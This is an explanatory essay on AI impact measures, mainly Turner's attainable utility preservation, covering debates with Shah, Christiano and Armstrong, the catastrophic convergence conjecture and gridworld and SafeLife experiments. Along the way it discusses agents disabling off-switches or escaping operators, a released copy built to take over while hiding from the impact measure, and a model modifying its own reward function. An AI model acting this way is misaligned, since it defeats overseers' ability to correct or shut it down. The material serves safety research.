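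The last reason is that the agent's product is a document, and nearly all of its consequences depend on what people do after reading it. If the agent ignores those consequences, a dangerous design has as little measured impact as a harmless one, but if it counts them, even a good design may have a large impact, because people will build the robots. AUP counts them insofar as they change what the agent could later achieve. A hostile AI system that seized the world's resources would change that greatly, so AUP could in principle distinguish a dangerous design from a harmless one. But the agent would have to predict what readers would learn from the design and what they would build next. If it underestimated the chance that its care robot design would help them build something dangerous, the penalty would be too small.

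Turner's procedure of slowly raising the budget doesn't remove the difficulty. As he acknowledged in *Towards a New Impact Measure*, designers can't tell which new plans the next increase will allow until they try it. With the made-up numbers above, designers raising the budget to allow the 60-unit task would allow the 40-unit catastrophe first.

Turner also expected the primary goal to point very roughly in the right direction, which would make the agent more likely to have some kinds of impact than others. Shah agreed that this helped. It makes an accident less likely when the goal is nearly right, but Turner wanted a safe impact measure to contain agents with the wrong goals too. The elder-care claim was the one Shah would withdraw if AUP's approval incentive and intent verification were strong.

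### The asteroid

Turner argued that an AUP agent would have some awareness of human values, because it would avoid doing things that might lead people to shut it down. Shah welcomed this but thought it captured only part of what people want. He argued that an AUP agent couldn't stop an asteroid from wiping out humanity, even though it would know that people wanted it to. It also couldn't build von Neumann probes (self-replicating spacecraft) for people who couldn't build them without its help. Turner replied that he thought the probes were possible but hadn't yet published his reasoning.

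Suppose the budget is one unit, the unit is 0.5, and an asteroid has a 90 percent chance of destroying the agent along with everyone else. If the agent survives, it can fully achieve any of its auxiliary goals, so each goal has an attainable utility of 0.1 if the agent does nothing and 1 if it deflects the asteroid. The penalty for deflecting it is 0.9 divided by 0.5, or 1.8. This is more than the maximum score of 1 that any plan can get on the primary goal, so the agent does nothing.

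If we replace the asteroid with operators who are 90 percent likely to switch the agent off, disabling the off-switch also raises each attainable utility from 0.1 to 1, so the penalty is again 1.8. Turner stated in *Towards a New Impact Measure* that his theorem about shutdown applies to anything that might disable the agent, not just off-switches. Doubling the budget to two units would reduce both penalties to 0.9, and an agent that could earn the full score of 1 would then be willing to deflect the asteroid or disable the switch.

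If survival is the only thing that changes the agent's abilities, AUP gives the same penalty to deflecting the asteroid and to escaping its operators. No budget therefore allows the first, which people want, without also allowing the second, which they dread. This is the clearest conflict between Shah's three properties in AUP itself. It matters less for ordinary work, because deflecting an asteroid goes far beyond Shah's own standard, which is what people used AI for in 2018. A designer could accept that a low-impact agent won't prevent natural disasters and use it for other things.

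### The search for a small catastrophe

Turner's most direct reply to Shah was that anyone who thought objective impact wasn't enough should first describe a terrible outcome with little objective impact. Turner had yet to see one.

One commenter proposed an agent that releases a copy of itself on the internet. The copy's only purposes are to take over the universe gradually and to keep the impact measure from detecting this. It uses resources that would otherwise go to waste, such as the output of distant stars. Turner replied that the copy would change what almost any agent could achieve, so AUP would penalize its release heavily. The commenter answered that the copy could replace whatever it took and give any agent it hindered exactly enough help to compensate. Turner then appealed to intent verification, but they never settled whether it would catch a copy that also helped slightly with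 the task. The scenario is contrived and requires the copy to cancel its effects almost perfectly, but a very capable agent with a reason to avoid the penalty would look for such plans.

Wei Dai, another participant in the thread, gave a simpler example. People might have the goal "never cause an instance of extreme suffering, including in computer simulations", which he thought was much like a goal of never losing to a machine at Go. An agent could simulate suffering minds as part of its own reasoning while changing very little outside its computer. Turner agreed that AUP doesn't prevent this, partly because its mathematics doesn't treat the agent's reasoning as something that can have an impact. He regarded it as a separate problem and a unique kind of catastrophe that his claim was never meant to cover.

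He also doubted that people have this goal in such an absolute form. If they did, learning that extreme suffering had ever occurred would partly ruin the universe for them forever. Wei Dai answered that people may want to avoid being responsible for such suffering, and that a superintelligent system could probably cause far worse suffering than any in history.

If safety means ruling out every catastrophic plan, Wei Dai's example is a counterexample to Turner's claim, because the outcome is terrible and AUP doesn't penalize it. Turner could exclude the example by defining a catastrophe as something that leaves people much less able to achieve their goals. Under that definition, nobody in these exchanges produced a small catastrophe that he accepted as one. But the definition is narrower than Shah's, and someone has to decide that the harms it excludes matter less or that another safeguard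 will deal with them.

### Who has to prove what

Shah didn't think that asking for counterexamples could settle the matter. He had usually tried to think of one himself before raising a worry, so he learned little from hearing that nobody else could. He also couldn't offer a definite failure of AUP, because he thought reasoning about all possible goals was too imprecise for anyone to be certain. Turner would need an argument that covered all possible cases to change Shah's mind. It could show that AUP did everything the intuitive concept of impact was supposed to do, or that AUP achieved the purposes behind that concept in some other way.

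Turner's informal argument that AUP would penalize every objectively impactful action does not establish this, because it does not show that every catastrophe results from such an action, which Shah doubted.

Turner distrusted the impossibility claim because similar claims had been wrong. *Towards a New Impact Measure* describes how his own earlier work had seemed strong evidence that impact had no simple core, and how he changed his mind. Before AUP, as far as he knew, nobody had been sure that any measure could satisfy even the first four properties on his list. He argued that people easily mistake "I don't presently see how to do it" for "it really can't be done". AUP itself was two months' work by one person. A later reviewer of the proposal partly supported him, writing that his work had taken impact measures far beyond what the reviewer had thought possible.

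This record is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of failure, but it is only loosely relevant to Shah's claim. The earlier obstacles were faults that a better formula could remove, such as offsetting or interfering with other people. Shah's claim is about the gap between any value-free formula and what people care about. He retreated from saying outright that the task was impossible, but he wanted anyone proposing a measure to explain why his argument didn't apply to it, just as someone with a plan for building AGI should explain how the AGI would form abstractions or why it wouldn't need to.

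Who carries the burden of proof depends on the decision. Before anyone relies on AUP to contain a very capable agent, its supporters need to show that it is safe. Such an agent would search through possible plans far more thoroughly than commenters on a forum, and a single catastrophic plan that they overlooked would be enough to make AUP unsafe. Turner largely accepted this standard, writing in *Towards a New Impact Measure* that he didn't claim AUP was "presently AGI-safe". For researchers deciding whether to keep looking for better measures, an unproved belief that none can exist is a weak reason to stop.

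Turner also complained that the Go argument didn't seem falsifiable. Shah replied that the example only illustrated his view, which could be falsified. He was right in principle, since one measure with all three properties would refute him. But showing that such a measure is safe would take an argument about every plan within its budget, because no number of harmless runs can rule out a catastrophic one. Showing that a measure is unsafe is easier, since it takes only one catastrophe within the budget.

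But a counterexample to AUP's formula wouldn't necessarily refute Turner's larger claim. He would have been "quite surprised" if the core idea were wrong, but he expected that the mathematics "probably still doesn't capture quite what we want". He could therefore attribute a missed catastrophe to the formula and keep the idea.

Another option is to accept Shah's conclusion and give up some objectivity. When Turner later asked for reasons to be pessimistic about impact measures, one respondent conceded that a measure might not be able to be both useful and truly value-agnostic, but added that this mattered little as long as the measure was easier to design than value learning in general. The robot that inferred Alice's preferences from her intact vase had already learned something close to an impact measure, without any instructions from her. The drawback, as Turner had warned, is that errors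 in the learned preferences carry over into the penalty.

### Harmful and intended changes of the same size

The disasters in these examples are mostly sudden or strange. Turner's request, *best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, followed a comment by Oliver Habryka, who had backed a grant for Turner but doubted that impact measures would bring much progress on the central problems of AI alignment. In the request, Turner repeated an objection, from the thread about his desired properties, that involves neither exotic values nor a cunning plan. He attributed it to "Paul", who appears to be the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

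Christiano expected AI to make the world change faster and become more complicated, until people had little idea what was happening or how to steer it. They would have to rely on AI to get anything done, and would lose the ability to choose where they were going. He thought this was more likely to happen over months or years than in one sudden failure. People would also want AI systems to negotiate, design and enforce agreements, improve institutions and help build better-aligned AI, all of which change the world a great deal. Christiano asked in what sense the terrible outcomes involved "higher objective impact than the intended behaviors".

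If there is no such sense, the inequality fails in the world as it is. A budget small enough to prevent the loss of control would also prevent the help people wanted in avoiding it. Christiano did describe a situation in which low impact would be the right aim. In it, people know how to build an AI system that could rapidly transform the world, have all agreed not to do so, and mainly fear doing it by accident. He considered this situation coherent but quite unlikely, although someone very pessimistic about other approaches to alignment might see it as the best hope.

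Turner replied that limiting each agent's impact would slow things down, because no single agent could push the world far in any direction or surprise people with a sudden gain in ability. He added that with a good measure, several agents acting together would have no more impact than their budgets combined, though he didn't claim that AUP had this property. Even with that guarantee, ten thousand agents with budgets of 100 units each could have a combined impact of a million units, so people could still gradually lose control if they deployed very large numbers of agents.

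Turner also hoped that low-impact systems could answer technical questions to help researchers with the rest of alignment. He admitted that using them in the obvious way wouldn't be low-impact, since people would act on the answers, and said he planned to explain how to get around this. One of his own reasons for pessimism was that if people know how to build powerful AI but not how to align it, the first person to set the budget too high or discard the measure "ends the game".

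## Impact redefined as a change in what people can achieve

Turner came to accept Shah's premise that how much an action changes the world differs from how much people mind the change. In *Reframing Impact* (2019–2020), a series of illustrated essays, he argued that researchers, himself included, had been measuring the wrong thing. When people call an event a big deal, they mean that it changes how well they can get what they want. Turner still believed that an agent could avoid catastrophes without knowing what people want. But because his concept of impact now referred to people's goals, he needed a new reason to think that a penalty could leave those goals out, and he found one in a conjecture about power.

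He had announced the change of approach in August 2019, in a comment on Barnett's *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (2019). He wrote that his 2018 list of desired properties should no longer guide the research, although he thought Shah's three were about right. He suspected that people who argued over such lists had different purposes in mind for impact measures. His own purpose came from the way designers give an agent a goal, watch what it does, and correct the goal until the agent does what they want. An agent can wreck this process by changing the world so that what people want is no longer feasible, or by gaining so much power that designers can't correct it. In July 2020 he added a note to the 2018 list saying he no longer endorsed it as a way to grade measures.

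### Value impact and objective impact

Turner built the new definition on three imagined events. In the first, every pebble on the planet Pebblia turns into a worthless block of obsidian. This devastates the robots who live there, because they care only about collections of pebbles, but it hardly matters to people. In the second, someone is torturing humans on another planet, Iniron, which horrifies people but doesn't matter to the robots because no pebbles are at stake. In the third, an asteroid strikes Earth. This is a disaster for everyone on Earth, including any robots there, because a robot that is destroyed can no longer collect pebbles.

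Turner called a change *value impact* if it matters to agents with particular goals, and *objective impact* if it matters to agents with almost any goal. Many events have both. When someone is promoted, the new position matters if they want that kind of work, while the extra money would help with nearly any goal. Objective impact is still local. Finding $100 helps the finder pursue any goal, but it makes no difference to the rest of the universe. Some agents consider all outcomes equally good, so they lose nothing in the asteroid strike. Turner set them aside because they wouldn't do much anyway.

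The definition fits the earlier notion of attainable utility. Write $V_i(s)$ for how well agent $i$ could achieve its own goal from state $s$. An event that changes the state from $s$ to $s'$ then has an impact on that agent of

$$V_i(s') - V_i(s)$$

The same event can have opposite impacts on two agents, even if they share a goal. Turner pointed out that when the sea floods a forest, deer become less able to survive and fish become more able.

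This formula doesn't include the size of the physical change. Jumbling stars that nobody can ever reach would rearrange a vast amount of matter but leave everyone's prospects the same. Turner also asked readers to imagine receiving a $20,000 bonus without knowing what anything is made of. He predicted that it would feel as significant as usual, which suggests that the feeling doesn't depend on a detailed description of the world. He had once tied impact to changes in the identity of objects, but now listed cases that this view missed, such as losing your keys, failing a critical test and having your heart broken.

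Daniel Filan later pointed out on AXRP that a small action can change the weather a year from now, which probably shouldn't count as a side effect, but deliberately sending a hurricane into an important city should. The new definition handles this case well because the hurricane prevents people in the city from doing much of what they otherwise could, while an ordinary change in the weather doesn't.

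The definition also weakens the earlier argument that every useful computation has a large impact because its heat changes the weather. An agent that measures impact only by what it could achieve itself can ignore most changes in the weather without describing the world in human terms, because it can do about as much in rain as in sunshine.

### People's abilities and the agent's own

An event's impact on Alice depends on what she wants, so calculating it requires information about her goals. Impact in this sense is therefore value-laden by Arbital's definition. The AUP penalty can remain value-agnostic because the agent calculates it from its own abilities. But designers want to protect people's abilities, and Turner needed a reason to expect that limiting changes in the agent's abilities would also protect people's.

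One reader of Barnett's survey thought the reason was that human goals are probably somewhere in the set, so an agent that leaves a wide enough range of goals achievable will probably leave ours achievable too. Turner rejected this. A thief who has stolen your television could easily give it back, but you may not be able to get him to. Likewise, an AI system's ability to give people what they want doesn't help them if the system won't use it.

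He now thought it had been a mistake to introduce AUP with a sum over all possible goals, which he called "a total red herring". The point was to have an agent do its task without gaining or losing power, and the penalty could even measure its ability to do that same task. His example was an agent that makes paperclips and is penalized for becoming more or less able to make them. This penalty can be calculated without reference to human goals.

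Turner also saw a way to use attainable utilities for value learning. People change their surroundings to suit their purposes. Setting a table, for example, makes it easier to have dinner there. An agent could observe which goals become easier for it to achieve as people act, and infer what they want without first having a model of humans. Turner expected the simplest version to fail, because the agent might find many degenerate goals that fit. But the idea means that computing attainable utilities can be part of either impact measurement or value learning, depending on whether the agent uses them to penalize its own actions or to work out what people are trying to do.

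### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Turner now linked the penalty to people's welfare through power, by which he meant the ability to achieve goals in general. He defined a catastrophe as something that destroys an agent's ability to get what it wants, and an objective catastrophe as something that does this to many agents. His catastrophic convergence conjecture holds that the optimal policies for an unaligned goal tend to cause catastrophes, because such a goal usually gives an agent a reason to seek power.

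A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the most reward possible. Turner called a reward function aligned if every policy that stays optimal as the agent cares more about the future does what people want. The conjecture applies to agents in the real world, or in a similarly complex environment that contains other agents, so a perfect tic-tac-toe player is not a counterexample.

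He derived the conjecture from two claims. The first is that people's long-term prospects remain reasonably good as long as they keep control over the future. The second is that, realistically, agents have a reason to take that control away only if doing so gives them power to pursue their own goals. Most agents want some control, because the future they would otherwise get isn't the one they prefer, and resources that one agent uses are not available to the rest. Two agents that each earn reward for drinking coffee will compete for it even though they have the same reward function.

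Turner reasoned that, if the conjecture is right, removing an agent's incentive to gain power also removes its reason to disrupt people's lives. The agent would preserve what people can achieve "without even knowing who we are or what we want". He pictured an idealized agent that is rewarded for its task and penalized for how much its actions change its power. He stressed that he meant the concept, not any existing formula. If its task were to make paperclips, the agent would improve production modestly. It wouldn't build lots of factories, copy itself or sit idle.

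This gave Turner a better answer to Shah. He now wanted a measure that was easy to specify and that assigned high impact to catastrophes and low impact to reasonable plans, which is close to Shah's own three properties. In the inequality that a safe and useful budget has to satisfy, $I(p)$ becomes the power that an agent gains by carrying out plan $p$. Turner claims that catastrophic plans need much more power than useful ones. If they need ten times as much, to use his figure from the conclusion of the series, designers can gradually reduce the penalty and the agent will adopt a reasonable plan well before a catastrophic one becomes worthwhile. Turner now had a reason to expect low-impact catastrophes to be rare, whereas in 2018 he had mostly challenged others to describe one.

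He gave the conjecture a 70 percent chance of being true and, assuming it was, gave the idealized agent an 85 percent chance of preventing catastrophe, for a combined probability of about 60 percent. He thought there was only a 25 percent chance that a simple formula that avoids catastrophe exists, and he acknowledged that he hadn't fully worked out how to put the concept into practice.

Shah welcomed the conjecture when he covered the series in his newsletter in March 2020, although he considered the argument for it intuitive and "certainly not ironclad". He thought the main aim should be to prevent AI systems from causing catastrophes intentionally, not to guarantee that they never make accidental mistakes. This standard is easier to meet than the one he used in 2018, when he took a safe measure to be one that rules out every catastrophic plan.

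### Does keeping control keep people safe?

The way people recover from losses gives some support to Turner's claim that they do reasonably well while they keep control. He accepted that human values are fragile, since a mind with every human value except a dislike of boredom might replay one experience forever. But he thought people's ability to get what they want was less fragile. With energy, time and competence, they can build something good after a setback, and much of what they care about adds up across places and times, so a loss in one place doesn't stop them from improving another.

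This leaves out harms like the torture in Turner's own example of Iniron, which is horrifying even though people on Earth are as powerful after they learn of it as they were before. One reader of the series argued that people feel this way about real events. They regret the Holocaust, and although later good counts too, it may not outweigh what happened. Another reader objected that the word "catastrophe" lumps together an asteroid that kills everyone and an AI system that sets out to torture them, which would be far worse. Turner agreed that some catastrophes are worse than others and said he had never meant the word to cover only the worst. His conjecture is about people losing control, so even if it is true, an agent could do something terrible that leaves them in control, such as simulating minds that suffer.

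### Harm without a gain in power

The conjecture is also too weak to support the argument that Turner built on it. Another reader pointed this out with a comparison to people teleported to the Moon, who tend to die because of a lack of oxygen but wouldn't necessarily live if they had some. Similarly, power-seeking could be the usual reason that misaligned goals lead to catastrophe, but catastrophes could still happen for other reasons after designers removed power-seeking. Turner needs the stronger claim that once an agent has nothing to gain from power, hardly any catastrophic plans remain worthwhile for it.

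Turner listed exceptions. An agent might have the goal of harming people, or mismanage a power grid and trigger a nuclear war. He considered such cases unrepresentative, because agents without a hostile goal seem to have little reason to hurt people badly except to gain power. He noted in his conclusion that Krakovna's intuitions pointed the other way. Turner's theorems on power-seeking don't settle the matter, since they cover only optimal policies in environments that the agent can observe completely. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad questions how much such theorems contribute to the case that AI may soon threaten humanity's existence.

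Indifference is a more ordinary danger than hostility. Suppose a robot runs a chemical plant and can either filter its waste or dump it in the river, which is slightly cheaper. Suppose also that the robot's own attainable utility is 0.8 either way, but dumping reduces that of the people downstream from 0.9 to 0.2. The robot gains no power by dumping, so it incurs no penalty, and it dumps the waste for the same reason that the robot with the box broke the vase. The penalty would apply only if dumping changed the robot's own attainable utility, for instance if people would shut it down in response.

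Turner could answer that an agent would have to acquire many plants to poison a continent, and that acquiring them would be a gain in power. The answer is good when the harm an agent can do grows with the resources it has gathered. It fails if a small act can set off a very large harm, or if people have already handed over the resources, as with an AI system that runs a power grid and can cause a blackout without gaining any more control.

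Another of Turner's thought experiments raises a similar difficulty. He imagined a traumatic event that leaves humans unable to get what they want but doesn't affect trout, AI systems or anything else. He used it to argue that human psychology is delicate, and that the event does reduce people's power. The event therefore fits the definition of catastrophe. But it doesn't change the AI system's power, so a penalty on changes in that power gives the system no reason to avoid causing it.

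The argument also assumes a single capable AI system. Turner excluded the wider effects of many people deploying similar agents, so the argument doesn't address Christiano's worry that people could lose control gradually without any single system seizing it. The penalty restricts well-meaning agents as much as dangerous ones, and Turner conceded that an AUP agent probably couldn't secure humanity's future on its own, because stopping hostile superintelligent systems early would require gaining power.

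So the reframing gives a good reason to think that an AUP agent won't take over the world to do its task better. It gives much weaker support for the broader claim that such an agent leaves people's abilities intact. On AXRP in 2021, Krakovna still doubted that a measure could be both value-agnostic and useful.

### Reward as a training signal

Turner later came to doubt an assumption behind all of this work, that reward functions are a way of "specifying goals". He calls this a misconception in warnings that now open several of his essays on AUP, including the original proposal. He had explained why in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022).

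Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to it, such as those that recognize rubbish and those that move the gripper. The robot may end up strongly disposed to put rubbish away without having button presses as a goal. So reward shapes how the robot makes decisions, and a designer can't infer from the reward function what the trained robot will pursue.

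The catastrophic convergence conjecture is about the policies that earn the most reward, and AUP works by subtracting a penalty from reward. If trained agents don't maximize reward, a badly specified reward function won't necessarily produce an agent that seeks power, and an AUP reward function won't necessarily produce one that avoids it. During training, the penalty would discourage actions that changed the agent's abilities. But a designer can't predict from the formula alone how the agent would treat an opportunity that never came up in training, such as a chance to escape its operators. Turner advised researchers to stop looking for objectives that are "safe to maximize", and AUP had been an attempt to write one.

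Mathematical guarantees that a learning algorithm will find the best policy don't close this gap, because they assume conditions, such as trying every action, that an agent can meet in a small grid world. Turner pointed out that an agent that tried everything in the real world would soon destroy itself.

His criticism applies mainly to agents that learn a policy directly from reward. The 2018 AUP agent was a planner, which compares possible plans and carries out the one with the highest score, so the penalty does enter into its choices. A critic of the 2022 essay argued that the line between these two kinds of agent is unclear, because a network trained directly on reward may learn to plan internally.

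In a later follow-up, Turner conceded that he had overlooked that language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about obtaining it. He now considers it more likely than he did in 2022 that a system will pursue reward for its own sake. He still thinks the evidence favours his view, and cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to nudge its model Claude into modifying its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. He also stands by his claim that reward functions don't represent goals in realistic settings. If he is right, designers who train a network with an AUP penalty will have to find out from its behaviour whether it avoids gaining power.

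## What penalties built from random goals detect and miss

Turner and his co-authors drew AUP's auxiliary goals at random for their experiments, so the goals contain no information about what people want. A penalty built from them can measure how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve those goals, but it may not distinguish the changes people mind from other changes.

### The bucket beside the pool

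Stuart Armstrong, an early researcher on low-impact AI, doubted that a penalty could measure impact without information about what people value. In his example, a bucket of water stands beside a swimming pool, and a robot's quickest route would knock the bucket into the pool. Probably nobody cares if the bucket holds ordinary water, but the spill is a real loss if the water has sentimental value to someone.

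Random goals can detect a spilled bucket even when none of them concerns buckets in particular. Suppose a room has ten squares and a bucket that is either full or spilled, which makes twenty states. Each auxiliary goal gives every state a random score between 0 and 1, and the robot is so patient that only the best state it can reach matters. Before the spill it can reach all twenty states, and the highest of twenty random scores averages 20/21, or 0.952. Afterwards it can reach only ten, and the average falls to 10/11, or 0.909. The spill therefore lowers the best reachable score by 0.043 on average, while walking around doesn't change it. But the drop is the same whether the bucket holds tap water or something irreplaceable.

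Turner replied that a reasonably far-sighted agent would walk round the bucket, because knocking it into the pool changes the attainable utility of most goals. He saw no real risk in the agent avoiding the bucket even if nobody would have missed it. Armstrong had also asked whether the random goals should depend on the water's salt content or its exact molecules. Turner thought the designer didn't need to decide this, because an agent that can't observe its whole environment uses goals defined over its sensory inputs. He also rejected the idea that AUP should work out what it means for people to be minimally affected. He said its purpose was to stop the agent from taking power away from people, so that they could still get the agent to do what they wanted.

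Armstrong accepted that the robot risks nothing by walking round this bucket. In other cases, though, the job requires the robot to kick the bucket or do something similar, and only human preferences distinguish these cases from the ones where it mustn't. He added that nearly every action permanently closes off some possibilities, so an agent that avoided anything disastrous for some possible goal would never act.

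Ruining one goal adds little to the total AUP penalty. With thirty equally attainable goals, an action that makes one impossible and leaves the rest alone has a scaled penalty of only 1/30. This keeps the agent from being too timid to be useful, but the ruined goal may be the one that people have.

Krakovna thought that molecules and reversibility were a distraction from Armstrong's point. She argued that if designers use human preferences to choose the auxiliary goals, AUP is no longer value-agnostic, and Turner and Armstrong should agree. If designers don't use human preferences, AUP may give both buckets the same penalty. Turner could answer that AUP works with many descriptions of the world, but these must record the differences people care about, and designers who don't use human preferences can't guarantee that theirs does. Turner and Armstrong both accepted her summary, though Turner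 thought the deeper disagreement was about what an impact measure has to achieve.

Krakovna is right about the bucket, because water with sentimental value can be chemically identical to tap water, and a sensor pointed at it would register nothing unusual. The example is much less damaging to Turner's aim of preventing catastrophes, since the robot either makes a needless detour or destroys a keepsake. Krakovna said on AXRP that she wasn't sure how much she liked the example.

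### The butterfly and the hurricane

Daniel Filan's examples involve much larger changes. In one, a butterfly changes the weather a year later, and in the other, someone steers a hurricane into a city. He asked Krakovna how the two cases differed, other than that people care more about one of them.

The effects of a butterfly's wingbeat are harder to predict than those of steering a hurricane, which matters because AUP's penalty compares expectations. Suppose an auxiliary goal requires a dry day next June, and the agent puts the chance of one at 70 percent. A wingbeat may change which days are dry, but the agent can't foresee how, so its estimate stays at 70 percent and the penalty is zero. To steer a hurricane into a city, an agent must predict where the storm will go, so it can also predict how the damage will affect its own goals.

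This separates the two cases without any information about human preferences, but only if the hurricane affects the agent. An agent running in a distant data centre might be able to do as much after the city floods as before, so its penalty would be small. And because AUP penalizes gains as well as losses, turning away a storm already heading for the city would incur the same penalty as steering a harmless one into it.

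### How preferences enter

Krakovna didn't think it was especially important to keep human preferences out of an impact measure. She suggested on AXRP that designers could include them in how the measure represents the world, in the weights it gives to different options, or both. Designers can also do this unintentionally.

Suppose the robot beside the pool could also empty the bucket onto the ground. If the designer records only whether the bucket is full, there are still twenty states, and knocking the bucket into the pool still lowers the attainable utility of an average goal by 0.043. If the designer also records whether the water went into the pool, there are thirty states, of which ten remain reachable after the spill, and the loss rises to 0.059. The penalty is about a third higher because the designer decided that the contents of the pool were worth recording.

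Labels can include such judgements too. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, built a simulated office in which every software tool has one of four labels: pure, read, write or destructive. Moving a calendar event counts as a write because the agent can correct it later. Sending an email only adds a message to the mailbox, but it counts as destructive because the recipients have read it. The destructive label covers whatever deletes data, reaches other people or moves money, which people have reason to care about.

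Even in Turner's idealized version, the weights on goals depend on people's choices. Goals that a short program can score get more weight, and a program's length depends on the programming language people choose. In a language with a built-in command for finding buckets, goals about buckets would count for more. For more realistic agents, Turner and colleagues suggested in 2019 that designers could reuse tasks the agent had already learned, such as handling vases or making widgets, as auxiliary goals for a more ambitious job. The designers would have chosen those tasks, probably because vases and equipment matter to them.

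A baseline also includes an assumption about what suits people. As Turner and colleagues pointed out, a designer who compares the world with its starting state assumes that this state is favourable to the correct goal. A designer who uses the inaction baseline assumes that the processes already under way at the start are favourable. Using the step-by-step version means assuming that people and other processes keep adjusting the world in response to what the agent does. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which is about insuring AI agents, makes these choices explicit in a contract that lists the parts of the world that count, such as ledgers, databases and legal commitments, and specifies which action counts as doing nothing.

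Armstrong concluded that a low-impact agent needs partial preferences, and that they are enough. A partial preference settles some comparisons and leaves others open. For example, the owner could tell the robot that the water in this bucket matters, without ranking it against everything else in the house. The example supports the claim that partial preferences are needed, since the robot can't treat the two kinds of water differently without some such information. It is harder to establish that they are enough, because people have to supply the right ones. The owner has to remember to mention the bucket, and impact measures were supposed to spare people from listing everything an agent might damage.

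### Five gridworlds

Filan gave a good reason to test these penalties instead of only reasoning about them. While preparing to interview Krakovna, he found that he had been wrong in an old blog post about what relative reachability would do in one example.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds in 2019. The agent could move in four directions or do nothing, for at most 20 steps. In four of the worlds it earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, and in the other it earned the same reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. Each world also had one side effect the researchers wanted the agent to avoid. They deducted 2 points for it in their own assessment, but the agent never observed the deduction.

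By default, the AUP agent had thirty auxiliary goals, each of which gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. Over 6,000 practice runs, it learned to estimate the attainable utility of each goal, moving at random for the first 4,000. One version of the agent learned its behaviour directly from the penalized reward, and another used a perfect model of the world to plan nine steps ahead. The researchers compared both with relative reachability and with an ordinary agent that had no penalty.

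| World | Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP, learning directly | AUP, planning ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Damage | Bumping into a person who paces back and forth | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Correction | Disabling the off-switch | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
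| Offset | Rescuing the vase, then putting it back on the belt | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |

Turner and colleagues considered it a key finding that AUP tended to preserve the agent's ability to pursue the correct goal even when that goal wasn't in the auxiliary set. In his 2022 thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner still called this surprising, because random goals are "uninformative about the correctly specified reward function". In the world with the crate, about five random goals were enough. The researchers inferred that an action which makes one goal less attainable tends to do the same to many others. If goals were not linked in this way, they would have expected to need an enormous number of random goals before one happened to resemble "don't have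 side effects".

The bucket calculation suggests why so few goals can be enough. A random goal misses the spill if its best state is still reachable, which has an even chance of happening because the spill rules out half the states. Five independent goals all miss the spill only one time in 32, and thirty all miss it about one time in a billion. But if an action rules out just one state in twenty, five random goals all miss it 77 percent of the time, however much people value that state. Random goals are good at detecting actions that rule out a large share of the states in the designer's description, whether or not people care about those states.

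The comparison with relative reachability is weak evidence about random goals in particular. Relative reachability failed to protect the off-switch because it counts only losses, and its baseline led the agent to put the vase back. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and counted gains. When they made AUP count only losses, it failed the off-switch test too. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes a later penalty that also uses the step-by-step inaction baseline and counts only negative changes.

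AUP also needed a suitable penalty coefficient. If the coefficient was small, the agent began to push the crate into the corner. If it was above 1, the agent never reached the goal square, because reaching it ended the run, which made every auxiliary goal unattainable and incurred the maximum penalty. This second failure comes more from how the grid worlds end than from anything a factory robot would face.

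The researchers built each small world around a harm they had chosen. A stuck crate, a missing person and a shutdown each close off many of the grid's few states, so the harm coincides with a large change. None of the worlds requires the agent to make a large, permanent change that nobody minds, as Armstrong's robot might have to. The pacing person is a moving object that disappears on contact, so the agent would have avoided a tumbleweed that behaved the same way. AUP passed these tests without using human preferences, but none of the tests required them.

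Small worlds can also fail to test what their designers intend. On AXRP, Krakovna gave her sushi world as an example. She had expected the older penalty on irreversible change to make the agent push the dish off the belt. But in that grid the agent can't restore the exact starting state even by pushing the dish off, so the penalty is the same whatever the agent does. The agent leaves the dish alone, and the penalty appears harmless, only because of how she built the grid.

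### One goal in SafeLife

Amodei and colleagues had proposed starting with toy environments, moving on to more complex ones, and eventually showing that a penalty worked in totally new applications. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley, provided an intermediate step, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid come to life or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. Wainwright and Eckersley thought AUP and relative reachability needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments like this one.

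*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) then tested AUP in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal. The earlier grid worlds had dozens of states, while SafeLife has billions, so giving each state its own random score was no longer practical. Instead, the agent wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and the researchers trained an autoencoder (a neural network) to compress each observation into one number. The auxiliary goal was to maximize this number. The agent spent a million steps learning how attainable that goal was and 3.9 million learning its task with the AUP penalty.

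The tasks were to create grey cells in marked places or to remove red ones. The levels also contained green patterns, which the task reward ignored. To measure side effects, the researchers compared the green cells at the end of a run with those that would have been there if the agent had done nothing. The table compares AUP with an agent that used the same learning algorithm without the penalty.

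| Task | Reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, simpler levels | Higher | 28% as many |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% as many |
| Create grey cells, more green patterns to avoid | Lower | 63% as many |
| Create grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 11% higher | 39% as many |

AUP therefore protected the green cells to some extent without any information that they mattered. Another agent received a crude penalty for every cell that differed from its initial state. It disturbed fewer green cells than AUP in two of the three tasks where the levels were otherwise static, but it earned less reward. AUP's advantage was clearest when yellow cells kept appearing, because the other agent then usually wandered erratically and earned no reward.

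The success of a single goal is difficult to explain. Turner and colleagues suggested that destroying a pattern makes most goals less attainable, so a penalty built from any one goal is likely to detect it. But using four or eight goals worked worse than using one, the opposite of what they had found in the grid worlds, and they didn't know why. AUP sometimes earned more reward than the unpenalized agent, and they suspected that the penalty might also be helping the agent learn the task. If so, some of the improvement may have had nothing to do with preserving abilities.

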